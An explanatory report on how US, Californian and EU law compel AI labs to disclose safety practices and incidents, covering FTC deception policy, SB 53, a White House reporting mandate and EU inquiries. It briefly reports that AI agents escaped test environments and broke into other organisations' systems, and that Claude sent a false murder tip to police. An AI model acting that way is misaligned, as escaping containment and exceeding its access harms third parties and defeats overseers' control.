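The FTC still pursues companies for false statements about their own products. It finalised an order against Workado, which allegedly claimed that its AI-text detector was developed on a broad range of writing when the underlying model was trained mainly on academic work. A quiet, retroactive change to privacy terms also seems to be the kind of deception the FTC pursues, though this will remain uncertain until it brings such a case against a lab. King and colleagues count three companies that the FTC had forced to delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it, but none was a large developer of language models.

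In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed to go further, announcing that it believes a company may deceive consumers if it secretly steers its AI's answers towards ideological goals. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concern. A company can protect itself by disclosing the steering prominently enough to change what people expect, but not by disclosing it only in terms of service or fine print.

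Lawyers disagree about how new the FTC's proposed policy statement is. Sayyed (2026) commented that the proposal was right to reaffirm that AI products are not exempt from deception law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* calls it a significant new theory because it extends the law from companies' claims about a product to its design.

The proposal could cover the hidden limits on Fable 5 that Anthropic had introduced and withdrawn three weeks earlier. Anthropic disclosed them in a single paragraph of a long system card, which looks buried by the FTC's proposed standard. In Anthropic's defence, the limits mostly affected AI developers, who are more likely than other customers to read a system card, and the company's motive was not obviously ideological.

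### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, is more precise but much narrower. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

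According to DLA Piper (2025), California's law bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from making them about their safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators added this exemption during the bill's passage and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and it would be negligible for the biggest labs.

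Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can too. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated data, so journalists won't be able to use it to check a rumour about a named lab. Legislators also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Claude's false murder tip, which a spam filter caught, would almost certainly not have qualified.

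The documents the public can read are also incomplete. ZwillGen notes that developers may remove material from them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A gap in a framework or system card is therefore not evidence of a cover-up, although some readers will see it as one.

Federal officials want to override some state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs", and the FTC responded in July with its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that federal law implicitly overrides such state laws where they conflict with it, and gives Colorado's AI Act as an example. At the end of August, a month after the comment period closed, the official record still listed the statement as a proposal.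 Even a final version would state only the agency's view, and the courts would decide whether it was right.

The argument barely applies to SB 53, which requires developers to publish information but does not dictate their models' answers. California also lets developers meet the law's incident-reporting requirement by following federal reporting rules in some circumstances. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Governor Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, so federal officials may still look for an argument that does apply to it.

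### The White House requirement

The federal disclosure requirement dates from 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its report on the false police tip and other unintended actions. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the task force's statement, which calls the process "not optional". But the task force did not define an incident or name a penalty.

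It is also unclear what law makes the process compulsory. The task force referred to an agreement that Trump had signed with the labs. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes it as nonbinding. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials planned a reporting system for labs but did not discuss new laws or rules.

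That leaves existing law, which experts doubt is strong enough. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, since both the developer and the user influence what it does. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports the FTC's position that consumer-protection law holds companies responsible for their agents' actions.

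The task force changed direction at a private meeting on 12 November, where its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They said the old enforcement standards may discourage companies from sharing important information. Readers who took the October headlines to mean that the government would punish labs for hiding incidents were already overestimating the rule, and they were further off after the November meeting. The requirement followed a company's accurate account of its own mistakes, and no rumour seems to have prompted it.

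### Europe's demands and its inquiries

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models must also assess the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Most of this information goes to officials or business customers, so the training summary is the main part that the public can check.

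Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. As The Next Web reported that month, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine developers for giving misleading answers to its questions.

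By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web summarised. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. As people repeat the news, they are likely to lose the distinction between a planned investigation and an open one.

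The inquiries are an early sign of what disclosure leads to, but they are an imperfect test of compulsory disclosure. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers tests of this kind. If they are right, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information that European law did not require and faced inquiries as a result, and other labs could conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. If they are wrong, hiding a serious incident would break the law, and disclosing it would be the safer choice. The scope of the exemption therefore matters for what other labs will publish, whatever the Commission decides about OpenAI and Anthropic.

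### Whether publishing reduces mistakes

Privacy policies offer about three decades of evidence on what happens when companies have to describe their practices. According to King and colleagues' review, people rarely read the policies, reading all of them would take hundreds of hours, and those who try often misunderstand them. Companies typically improve the design of their notices only after a regulator orders it or someone sues.

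California's privacy law requires companies to list the kinds of personal data they collect, where they get it and why. All six companies in the review had to comply, but their policies still often lacked essential information about chat data. King and colleagues also expect little from California's newer law on training data, because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

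But comparing six companies was possible only because the documents existed. Compulsory publication seems to work through a small number of specialists, such as researchers, reporters, lawyers and rivals, who read the documents closely and tell everyone else. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 became public this way within hours. The benefit depends on how careful the specialists are, and law firms and fact-checkers were among those who got OpenAI's rules wrong in 2025.

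The outdated screenshots people shared in November also came from this system card. Each page a lab adds gives people more to quote without its date or conditions. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers that materially change their safety frameworks to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. No American law described here requires this for the policies that most rumours are about.

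Liability may also make companies say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ban on misleading statements gives labs a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, in interviews as well as on their websites. The post offers no evidence that this has happened, and its author says they don't know what would hold up in court. The good-faith exemption weakens the argument. So does the duty to publish a framework, which a lab can't meet by staying silent, though it can write a vague one. The task force's request in November rested on a similar worry about enforcement.

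Companies may word their terms vaguely because a sentence such as "we may use your data to improve our services" is almost impossible to prove false, which helps them avoid a deception case. But vague terms also can't refute a rumour, so they leave customers unsure whether it is true, as Google's terms did during the Gmail scare. The FTC could discourage vague terms by treating a broad permission as misleading when it hides a specific practice. Its rules on omissions and overall impression seem to allow this.

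Researchers could check whether SB 53 has made labs vaguer by comparing system cards from before and after 1 January 2026. They could count the specific test results, the commitments that an outsider could verify, and the uses of "may". Developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which have lighter duties, would be a rough comparison group. The main difficulty is that the models changed too. Even without the law, a more capable model needs a longer card, and a lab with more alarming results has more reason to choose its words carefully.
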